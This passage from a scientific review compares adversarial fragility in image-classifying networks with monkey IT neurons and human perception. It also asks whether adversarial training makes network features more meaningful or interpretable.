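Images that shifted the neurons' joint response also tended to change people's answers, so the joint response and perception seem to change together at these sizes. Images designed to fool a group of 14 networks did fool them but had essentially no effect on the monkeys' neurons.

Yuan and colleagues found that turning half of the faces into the other species took changes over 100 times smaller for the networks than for people, measured by mean squared difference. Measured by L2 budget, the changes were about 19 times smaller for turning human faces into monkey faces and 11 times smaller for the reverse. They add that even this probably exaggerates the gap, because the best attack is much easier to find on a network. Their model of the neurons was an ordinary network fitted to 22 neurons in one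 monkey, and they did not refit it each day as Guo and colleagues did. The results therefore show that visible changes can mislead a population of IT neurons, but they do not rule out that smaller, better-chosen changes could do the same.

### What the spread of variance says about smoothness

Researchers can also infer how smoothly a population of neurons responds without attacking it. They record many neurons and find the pattern of joint activity that varies most across pictures, then the next most variable pattern at right angles to the first, and so on. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues did this for about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found that the variance of the *n*th pattern fell roughly as 1/n.

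A toy model from Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, shows why the speed of this decline matters. Its neurons encode one angle θ, such as the tilt of a line. The *n*th pair of neurons responds with

n^(−α/2) · cos(nθ) and n^(−α/2) · sin(nθ)

so the variance falls as n^(−α). Later pairs carry finer detail, because their responses go up and down *n* times as the line makes one full turn. The squared rate at which the whole population's activity changes with θ is

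1^(2−α) + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + …

If α is 4, the terms are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1.65. If α is 2, every term is 1, so the sum grows without limit as more neurons are added, and a tiny tilt of the line could change the population's activity enormously. The boundary between these two cases is at α = 3.

Stringer and colleagues proved that the boundary is 1 + 2/*d* for inputs that can vary in *d* independent ways. Photographs can vary in a great many ways, so their boundary is close to 1. The mouse neurons therefore seemed to represent about as much fine detail as a smooth code allows.

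Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested whether this decline makes artificial networks robust. They trained small classifiers of handwritten digits on unaltered images, with a penalty for departing from 1/n, and the classifiers became harder to attack. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, applying the penalty to all three layers helped, but applying it to the last layer alone did not. A different penalty, which directly discouraged sensitivity to the input, gave more robustness without producing a 1/n decline, so a network can be robust without one.

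The theory is also hard to apply to IT neurons. The proof concerns a population that grows without limit. The sum above is finite in any finite population, so the effect of a change at a budget of 1 can't be calculated from the decline in variance. The measurements also come from visual areas earlier than IT. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) finds that the later patterns in mouse V1 fade faster than 1/n, which would make the code smoother than Stringer and colleagues thought. It also finds that the dominant patterns represent visual features much more faithfully than single neurons do, and that models predict them over 25% better.

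Tatsukawa and Teramae prove that a population in their model keeps its information about θ even when α is below the boundary, which favours the argument from populations. A decoder can ignore the oversensitive fine patterns and recover the angle from the coarse ones. But their proof assumes random disturbances, whereas an attacker would choose changes that also affect the coarse patterns.

### Sensitivity as a test of brain models

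Researchers usually judge a network as a model of the brain by how well it predicts recorded responses to new pictures. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted many networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs, using regions selective for faces, bodies and scenes. By this measure, the networks performed about equally well. But changes to the pictures at a budget of 5 could greatly alter the standard models' predictions, and changes that disrupted one standard model had little effect on the others.

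Models built on adversarially trained networks were much more stable. When the search was allowed to make larger changes to a picture, the changes that moved these models' predictions also made sense to people. For example, the search raised the predicted response of the face region by making a picture more face-like.

McNeal and Ratan Murty reason that a good model's predictions should stay the same when people cannot see the change to a picture. The recordings by Guo and colleagues cast doubt on this for small clusters of neurons, which responded to changes even at a budget of 1. A scan pools many more neurons, so its signal could be more stable, but McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures. Until someone does, it is unclear how sensitive a good model should be, and the most stable model could be too stable.

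*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tests whether two systems lean towards the same categories on the same pictures. Nine adversarially trained networks agreed closely with one another but poorly with neurons in macaque IT and V4, an earlier visual area. So units in a robust network can be about as sensitive as IT neurons even if the network sorts pictures differently from those neurons.

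### An attack and an illusion with the same cause

Nobody knows exactly what a fragile site in IT computes. The neurons that detect motion in flies are much better understood, and *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) traces an attack to its cause in a model of them. The model has 45,669 neurons wired like a real fly's visual system. A classifier uses the output of its motion detectors to predict whether an approaching object will hit the fly.

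The group searched for surface textures that made the classifier miss a collision, favouring textures close to the original but allowing visible changes. They then found other textures that restored the right answer despite being just as unlike the training examples, so unfamiliarity alone could not explain the failure.

This happened because the detectors compare the brightness at one point a moment ago with the brightness at a neighbouring point now, by multiplying them. If brightness is measured relative to the average, a bright spot moving from A to B gives (+1) × (+1) = +1, which signals motion towards B. If the spot turns dark on the way, the product is (+1) × (−1) = −1, which signals motion in the opposite direction. The reverse-phi illusion uses this effect by swapping light and dark between frames. Real flies turn the wrong way when they see it, and people also see the motion reverse.

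The attacking textures reversed the same comparison. When Garcia-Duran and colleagues designed textures solely to reverse it, without using the network, the estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. Textures designed to strengthen the comparison kept the probability above 0.8. The label "motion detector" is correct for these neurons, but the calculation they use to detect motion also makes them easy to fool.

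The model with the fly's detailed wiring was less robust than two comparison networks without it under almost every disturbance tested, including nearly all the deliberate attacks. The group has not yet shown the textures to real flies, whose brains have additional neurons between the motion detectors and the escape response.

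## How far small image changes alter what people see

A recording site in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex can respond very differently to a picture after a change that people would hardly notice, but the monkey never reported what it saw. Since 2018, several groups have tested people, who can report what they see. They used neural networks to design small changes to photographs, showed the results to volunteers and counted how many answers changed. The answers shifted by a few percentage points in some experiments, while in one experiment about 90% of them changed. The size of the effect depends mostly on which network guided the changes, how visible they were and what the volunteers had to decide.

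### A glimpse of a photograph

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, searched for perturbations that fooled ten ordinary image classifiers at once, hoping they would also fool people. They brought the classifiers closer to human sight mainly by adding a first layer that blurs a picture more with distance from the centre of gaze.

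The 38 volunteers saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". People make mistakes after such short glimpses even when the photographs are unaltered, so a small effect can show up in the error rate. The short exposure also leaves little time for signals to travel back from later brain areas to earlier ones, and the ten classifiers had no such feedback.

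Elsayed and colleagues changed colour values by up to 32 grey levels, which people can easily see. They wanted perturbations strong enough that they might work, but weak enough that anyone with time to look would still recognise the object. If every value in a 224 × 224 picture changed by 32 levels, the perturbation's L2 size would be about 49.

People made more errors on the altered photographs than on the originals. That result proves little by itself, because almost any strong pattern added to a photograph makes it harder to recognise.

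### Why the perturbation has to be flipped

For a fairer comparison, the group turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the photographs. Unlike random noise, a flipped perturbation has the same size, colours and mixture of fine and coarse detail as the upright one. But it no longer lines up with the picture, so a pattern that reshaped a dog's ear might now fall across its paws. In two classifiers not used in the search, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. If people also make more errors with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, a general loss of picture quality can't be the reason.

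The volunteers did make more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped. Some worked on more than one pair of categories, which gave 91 comparisons, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbations in 61 of them. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an average increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points. Their experiment had the same design and numbers of participants, so their figure probably describes the same data, not an independent test.

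Flipping the perturbation leaves another possible explanation. An upright perturbation might cover the parts of a dog that distinguish it from a cat, whereas a flipped one would miss them. People would then make more errors even though the dog looked no more like a cat. Elsayed and colleagues ruled this out by altering pictures that contained neither animal, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog" by up to 40 grey levels. Volunteers could answer only "cat" or "dog", and they picked the intended animal more often than chance. The same held for spiders and snakes and for broccoli and cabbage. The bias was clear among quick answers but not statistically significant among the slowest third.

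Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may have obscured important details, which may still explain part of the increase in errors. When 50 other people judged the pictures of cats and dogs with no time limit, they were wrong on 13.5% of those with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones.

### Two altered copies of the same picture

When people have time to look at an image, the object in it determines their answer, and a faint pattern is unlikely to change that answer. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the object could not determine the answer. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked questions such as which copy looked more like a cat. The perturbations changed colour values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels.

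| The two copies | People | Average bias towards the predicted copy |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

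The bias is in percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. "Cat" and "truck" stand for several categories.

Each of the three designs has a weakness that another one avoids. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like by sharpening the photograph. The second controls for sharpening with a flipped copy, but the upright perturbations looked more distorted, and people might have chosen on that basis. A separate check suggested that they did not. The third uses the same pair of copies for both questions, so a general preference for one copy could not produce the result. Its drawback is that people had to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

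People showed a reliable bias even when no colour value changed by more than 2 grey levels, a change they mostly fail to notice. In the third design, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time with changes this small. If the perturbation determined some choices and people guessed the rest, it determined about 4% of all choices. An ordinary network not used in the search made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time, which corresponds to about 71% by the same calculation. People therefore respond to some of the faint patterns that sway networks, but much more weakly. They made few errors when the group asked them to identify single pictures altered by up to 16 grey levels.

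People may have been responding to edges in the perturbations. In a further experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues asked nearly 400 people which of two perturbed copies looked more like the target. One perturbation came from a network based on self-attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers, and the other from a convolutional network, which applies small local filters across the picture. People preferred the self-attention perturbations, which contained stronger edges, often along the outlines of objects. Across the pairs, people also tended to choose the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

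### Letting a robust network choose the changes

Gaziv and colleagues, whose 2023 experiment changed about 90% of people's answers, used a more ordinary task. The 119 participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, with no interrupting pattern afterwards, and chose one of nine animal categories. The main difference from the earlier studies was that the group searched for perturbations on several versions of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and three given adversarial training at different strengths.

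The 90% figure comes from perturbations designed only to move the answer away from the original category, at an L2 budget of 30. The group also targeted particular animals, for example by altering a dog until the robust network classified it as a fish. At the same budget, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time.

The perturbations raised the chance of a particular wrong answer roughly fortyfold. In the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misidentified 11.6% of the unaltered photographs, or an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong categories. Comparing the results with the 11% expected from guessing among nine categories would understate the effect.

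Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and neither had blending a photograph with one of the intended animal within the size limit. So the size of a change matters less than its direction, as it did for the 10,000-pixel readout, and the robust network's perturbations followed directions that affect what people see.

The ordinary network's failure is compatible with the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found with ordinary networks. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name the animal, and Veerabadran and colleagues also saw few errors on that kind of task. An ordinary network's perturbations have a weak influence that shows up mainly when the task prevents people from relying on the obvious content.

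Perturbations still had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as a robust network's. Because nobody can attack a person directly, Gaziv and colleagues made this comparison with a second robust network, trained separately from the one that had guided the search for perturbations.

### Low norm does not mean imperceptible

Gaziv and colleagues describe an L2 budget of 30 as "low-norm", but it corresponds to a typical change of 20 grey levels per colour value, which people can plainly see. In pilot tests by McNeal and Ratan Murty, people did not notice the noise at a budget of 5, which corresponds to about 3 grey levels if it is also an L2 budget.

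Gaziv and colleagues chose the limit of 30 because random noise of that size hardly affects people's answers. People misidentified 13.4% of the noisy photographs, compared with 11.6% of the clean ones, although they could presumably see the noise. The limit is also small compared with the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, which is about 130.

Smaller changes also have some effect. With the most effective robust network, people began to choose the intended animal more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, a change they would probably notice only if they were looking for it.

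Other attacks set no limit on the size of the change and try to keep the picture natural by shifting its colours or redrawing it with an image generator. Fazlija (2025) tested six of these attacks with 346 people, and none reliably produced pictures that passed as unaltered. A claim that a change is imperceptible therefore needs a test with people, whatever method produced the change.

### Mistaken people or changed pictures

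If a search alters a photograph of a dog and a person then says it shows a fish, they may be mistaken, or the picture may now partly show a fish. Only the mistake would resemble a fragile feature.

Elsayed and colleagues argue that their volunteers were mistaken, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original answer. For robust networks, however, the supplement to the 2023 study reports that the share of changed answers at a budget of 20 stayed about the same as viewing time rose from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. If people had misread the picture at first glance, more time would be expected to reduce that share, though 0.8 seconds is still too short for careful study.

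Gaziv and colleagues also started the search from pure noise. People then chose the intended animal 70% of the time, more often than when the search started from a photograph of a different animal. The noise contained nothing to misidentify, so the search must have added something that people took for the animal. The pictures were not always convincing, and people had to choose one of the nine animals even if they saw none.

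These perturbations can also help people recognise images, which is better evidence that they contain visible, meaningful content. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) ran the search in the opposite direction, altering photographs to make a robust network more confident of the correct category. People then recognised animals more accurately, and the improvement grew with the perturbation budget. Standard methods of adjusting light and contrast did not help, although they changed the pictures more.

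The same study used altered pictures to teach people unfamiliar categories. In photographs of one kind of moth, the search enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. Learners began with easy, strongly enhanced pictures and moved on to harder, less altered ones. On a later test with unaltered pictures, their accuracy exceeded chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than that of people who had trained on ordinary pictures in random order. Both the enhancement and the choice of easy pictures contributed to this gain. Still, the perturbations made the pictures easier to recognise, which suggests that they exaggerated at least some patterns people can see.

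When perturbations come from robust networks, a changed answer often follows a visible change in what the picture shows. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence that human recognition is fragile in the way a bird-head neuron in VGG-16 is. The bias at 2 grey levels is closer to that kind of fragility because the object remains plainly visible, but the bias is very small.

### Can people guess what the network saw?

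Another way to compare people with networks is to show people an image that a network has misclassified and ask them to guess the network's answer. Zhou and Firestone did this in eight experiments with about 1,800 people (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2019). Many of the images were abstract patterns that a classifier confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. Others showed coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise, or objects with a misleading surface texture.

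Zhou and Firestone concluded that people could anticipate the networks' answers surprisingly well. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured success:

| Images and choices | People who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
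|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 choices | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Textured objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

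The first column of percentages shows how many people did better than chance, but not by how much. With 48 labels and 48 images, random guessing gets one right on average, so anyone with at least two correct answers was counted as agreeing with the network. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one correct answer as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing under this rule. People still matched the network about five times as often as chance on average, so they were not only guessing, but none of the 335 people who saw all 48 labels matched it on even half of the images.

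The choice of wrong answers matters even more. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and gave people four labels to choose from. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. For another group of people, the researchers chose wrong labels for objects that shared some visible feature with the image. The network had classified one pattern, which contained a bright orange curve, as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen from all 1,000 of its labels with more than 99% confidence.

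People can therefore use colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels, but these features rarely lead them to the network's answer. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this objection, so they offered the network's first and second choices in one experiment. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network's second choice need not be the most tempting alternative for a person. They hand-picked their own alternatives to be tempting, so the 28.5% comes from a deliberately harsh test and the 74% from a lenient one.

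The choice of images had a similar effect. For each label, several patterns fooled the network equally well. When Dujmović and colleagues used the patterns that people had judged most like the labelled object, people agreed with the network well above chance. With the patterns judged least like it, agreement fell below chance. One pattern that the network labelled a chain-link fence does look like one. But people matched none of the images of static that the researchers made to the network's label more often than chance. Selecting images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks didn't help people pick the network's label either, once the wrong labels were tempting.

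Most of these images were not made by slightly changing photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about fragility. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known panda photograph that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a faint perturbation is added. But they also point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, a distinction that helps in interpreting all of these studies. Neither a classifier's label nor a person's choice from a list can show this difference. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked which omelette looked more like a cat, they measured a faint resemblance that people could detect without mistaking an omelette for a cat.

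### Searching for weak points through a substitute

All these experiments used perturbations made by attacking a network, not a person. When an attack fails on people, they may be robust, or the network may just have been a poor substitute for them. Elsayed and colleagues suggested both explanations in 2018 for why their perturbations stopped working when people had time to look. Feedback between brain areas might correct the error, or people might be vulnerable to other perturbations that attacks on networks without such feedback cannot find.

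A poor model of human vision can make people's answers seem more stable than they are. If Gaziv and colleagues had used only the ordinary ResNet-50, people's answers would have seemed almost completely stable up to a budget of 30. When they used a robust version of the same network, with the same task and budget, most of the answers changed. They therefore treat their figures as lower bounds on how often a change within the budget can alter an answer. A better model of human vision might find smaller changes that work, or reach more of the intended categories.

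Current models of human perception could be much better. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust networks did no better than chance at predicting people's answers to images designed to make those networks disagree with another network. Some IT sites also respond strongly to changes at budgets of 1 to 4, so we can't rule out that smaller perturbations alter perception.

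The eye's limits may partly protect people from small image changes. A network receives the image as exact numbers, while a person views it on a screen with limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast. Zhou and Firestone point out that some published perturbations are too small to change any pixel as a monitor displays it. People's immunity to these perturbations is therefore no evidence of how the brain recognises objects.

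Researchers have recently started to look for images that particular people see differently. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that two networks classified differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. In tests with 246 people, participants disagreed about more than half of the digits. The group then had 18 people each judge about 500 digits and adjusted a separate network to imitate each person. They used pairs of these networks to generate new digits meant to make the two people give different answers.

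When a pair split between the two intended answers, each person gave the answer meant for them more often than with the earlier digits, an improvement of about 12%. The share of digits that split a pair this way rose by only about 3%. These digits were ambiguous from the start and had no perturbation budget, so the experiment does not measure how small a change can alter what someone sees. But it resembles the first round of the daily cycle that Guo and colleagues used on the monkey. Repeating it with photographs, a strict budget and several rounds of correction for each person would bring the lower bound closer to the true worst case.

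## Whether making a network robust makes its features more meaningful

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks changed people's answers most often, which suggests that training a network to resist attack brings its features closer to the ones people use. Adversarial training makes some features easier to recognise, but making a network more robust does not reliably make its features more meaningful, so fragility and lack of meaning do not seem to be the same defect. A network can also become so stable that it misses real changes in a picture.

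### Training against the worst nearby input

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training instead looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an image, y is its label, E is the average over the training data and δ can be any change within the budget. In practice, the maximum and the minimum alternate. For each batch of images, a search follows the gradient for a few steps to find a damaging perturbation of every image. The weights then move to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels. This gives the network new weak points, so the search starts again with the next batch.

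The repeated searches slow training, and the network may need more data. It also usually loses some accuracy on ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues studied four high-performing robust classifiers, which got 71% to 80% of unaltered ImageNet photographs right. When an attack could change each colour value by 4 grey levels, they got 42% to 62% right, so even these networks are only partly robust.

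Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In their artificial task, one strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time. The average of many weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but a small shift in each of them reverses it, as with the pixels in the cat-and-dog readout.

Suppose a classifier gets 99% of ordinary inputs right. On 5% of inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. The classifier is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. An attack creates the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs by making the weak features wrong where the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95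 × 0.2 = 19%. A classifier that ignores the weak features gets 95% of inputs right with or without an attack.

This choice may not be necessary with real photographs, but the example shows why adversarial training might make features more meaningful. The training discourages the use of faint patterns, which people tend not to see.

### The early evidence for a link

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel, which shows how strongly that pixel affects the loss. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but traced edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones. When the group attacked robust networks with changes far larger than those used in training, the altered photographs often looked like members of another class. The group described its work on gradients as exploratory.

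A year later, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* rebuilt photographs from the activity of the last hidden layer, much as Ilyas and colleagues did to filter out brittle patterns. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the unrelated photograph used as the starting point. The result from a robust network resembled the target photograph, even when the target showed a kind of object absent from the training data. The activity of a robust network therefore reflects much more of what is visible in the picture.

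Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted noise until one stage of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural image, producing what is called a model metamer. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise the same object in the metamer as in the original image.

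People identified metamers from the last stages of ordinary networks at close to chance, although the networks classified them correctly. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were more recognisable in every case, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not produce this improvement. Results were broadly similar when people listened to metamers of spoken words from speech-recognition networks.

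### Clearer pictures of a unit

All this evidence comes from images or sounds that a search produced. Interpretability concerns ordinary inputs, so it needs a different test.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran one on 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine networks, including an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. People saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs excited it more. When the example images were synthetic, people did substantially better on the robust network than on the ordinary one. But natural photographs helped more on every network. With those, people were right about 80% of the time, and the group found no practically relevant differences between the networks.

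Adversarial training therefore seems to have improved the synthetic pictures more than the units. A search for an image that excites a unit can exploit noise-like patterns in an ordinary network, but fewer such patterns work in a robust one. A clear synthetic picture may show only that noise does not easily trigger the unit. That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean the unit fits its label better. But the test included only one robust network, and it compared photographs at the extremes of a unit's response. People did much worse when the researchers made the choice harder.

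More accurate networks were not easier to interpret either, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and Goetschalckx, 2026) found the same for six vision transformers. The accuracy a network loses through adversarial training is therefore a poor guide to whether the training makes its units easier to understand.

### More robustness, no clear gain in recognition

If robustness itself made features meaningful, the most robust networks should produce the most recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and recognisability across all their vision models, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

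Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier, that were made more robust without adversarial training. One smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two were equally robust, but the first produced much more recognisable metamers. They conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

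Beyond some point, more robustness may make a network's features less meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used an automatic measure of how perceptually meaningful a network's gradients are. On small photographs, the score rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell.

### Images that divide robust networks

Robust networks can also disagree with people about what a picture shows. Reznik and colleagues took two robust classifiers at a time and assigned each a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". They searched an image generator's inputs for one that produced a picture each classifier confidently put in its assigned class. With four classifiers and eight classes, this gave 1,008 pictures. For each picture, ten people chose between the two classes.

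Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another classifier. The majority answer of the other nine people matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The way the group selected the pictures explains part of the first result. The two classifiers compared on each picture always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches any person's choice. Their scores on shared pictures must add up to 100%, and the average for the four classifiers has to be about 50% however good they are. The individual scores could still have differed widely, so it is informative that none of the four scored well above the others. If one classifier had drawn its category boundaries where people do, it would have matched people in most of its disagreements, and the other three would have scored below 50%. In simulations of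 this case, that classifier matched people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

The search also selects for each classifier's own errors. When the same classifiers judged pictures made so that the other three would disagree, they matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The comparison with these 17 is fairer, although pictures that some robust networks disagree on are probably hard for others as well. Agreement with people did not increase with robustness across the 17.

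Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training helped. They recount an earlier study of small images in which people tended to prefer the robust network's answer when it and an ordinary network gave different answers. Adversarial training may well bring a network's categories closer to people's, but a considerable gap remains. This is unsurprising because the training only constrains answers close to the training photographs, and these pictures could be any distance from them.

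### Closer to one another than to a monkey

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* includes ordinary networks in its comparison with monkeys. For pairs of categories, such as boats and planes, it measures how strongly each of two systems leans towards one category over the other on every picture, then correlates these measurements between the two systems.

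| Systems compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys (V4 and IT neurons) | 0.57 |
| Ordinary networks and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Robust networks and monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more alike but no closer to the monkeys. Feather and colleagues similarly found that other networks recognised the metamers of robust networks more often, which suggests that the training removes some of a network's quirks. The features that remain are not necessarily the ones primates use. However, the monkey data cover only 100 neurons in each of two animals.

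Robust networks also make different mistakes from people. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) examined lopsided errors, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. Robustness training made networks' errors less lopsided, and so closer to people's, but the lopsidedness was still more narrowly concentrated than in people.

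### Smaller circuits in a language model

Making a network robust may leave fewer features to explain, even if they do not become more human-like. In September 2026, Elimadi tested this by having the ordinary and robust copies of GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Both copies did this almost perfectly. At the relevant words, 1,196 autoencoder latents were active for the robust copy and 1,612 for the ordinary one.

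Elimadi then looked for the circuit, the part of the network needed to reproduce the behaviour. The method ranks the network's 32,491 internal connections by importance, keeps the top ones at their normal values, and gives the rest the values they have when the two names are swapped. If the model's output still favours "Mary" nearly as strongly as before, the circuit is a faithful account of the behaviour.

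| Share of the normal preference recovered | Connections needed, ordinary copy | Connections needed, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy has the advantage only when the explanation must be nearly complete. The counts are approximate because Elimadi tried a limited set of sizes. Still, the advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four robust copies that passed the study's checks, and again with different training text. The robust copy performed noticeably worse on a second task, comparing years, so a smaller circuit there could reflect a weaker ability.

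A small circuit is easier to study, but its parts may still be hard to describe. Elimadi did not test whether people could describe the robust copy's latents more accurately.

### Stable when the content changes

A perfectly stable feature could be useless. If a dog detector doesn't respond when someone paints a dog into the picture, its low sensitivity is a fault, which researchers call excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that ordinary networks have this fault, since what an image shows can change without changing their hidden activity.

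Adversarial training can make the problem worse. It assumes that no change within the allowed size alters the correct label, but the size of a pixel change doesn't determine whether it alters what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple with a change of L2 size 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch in place. A network that keeps its answer under every change of that size will correctly label the noisy image a goldfinch, but it will also give that label to the pineapple.

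The group tested this on handwritten digits, the only images for which networks could then withstand large perturbations. They altered digits within a fixed limit so that people would read them differently, and 40 people judged the results. One network was mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it was defined so that the original label counted as right even when the digit had become a different one.

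An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the digits that people read differently after an automatic or hand-made change of up to 0.4, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks. An overly large training budget cannot fully explain this gap, because even networks trained with small budgets were more likely than undefended ones to misread such digits.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to features that are *too* robust. In this collection of digits, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect it. Someone looking at the digits that activate this feature most strongly might well label it "eight", even though it does not detect the shape of an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

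Later work found related problems with photographs. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) altered pictures to resemble unrelated ones while keeping a network's confidence in its original answer constant. Robust networks were insensitive to changes much larger than those they were trained to resist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the range of images that networks and people assign to a class. Even highly robust networks differed enormously from people, although the most robust ones came closer for some classes.

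Tramèr and colleagues tested robust networks' final answers, which can stay the same while the features behind them change. Their experiments therefore show that robust answers can be insensitive to a picture's content, but not that the individual features are. These results may be compatible with the finding that a robust network's activity reveals what is in a picture because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, the two concern different parts of a network.

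### Which way the link runs

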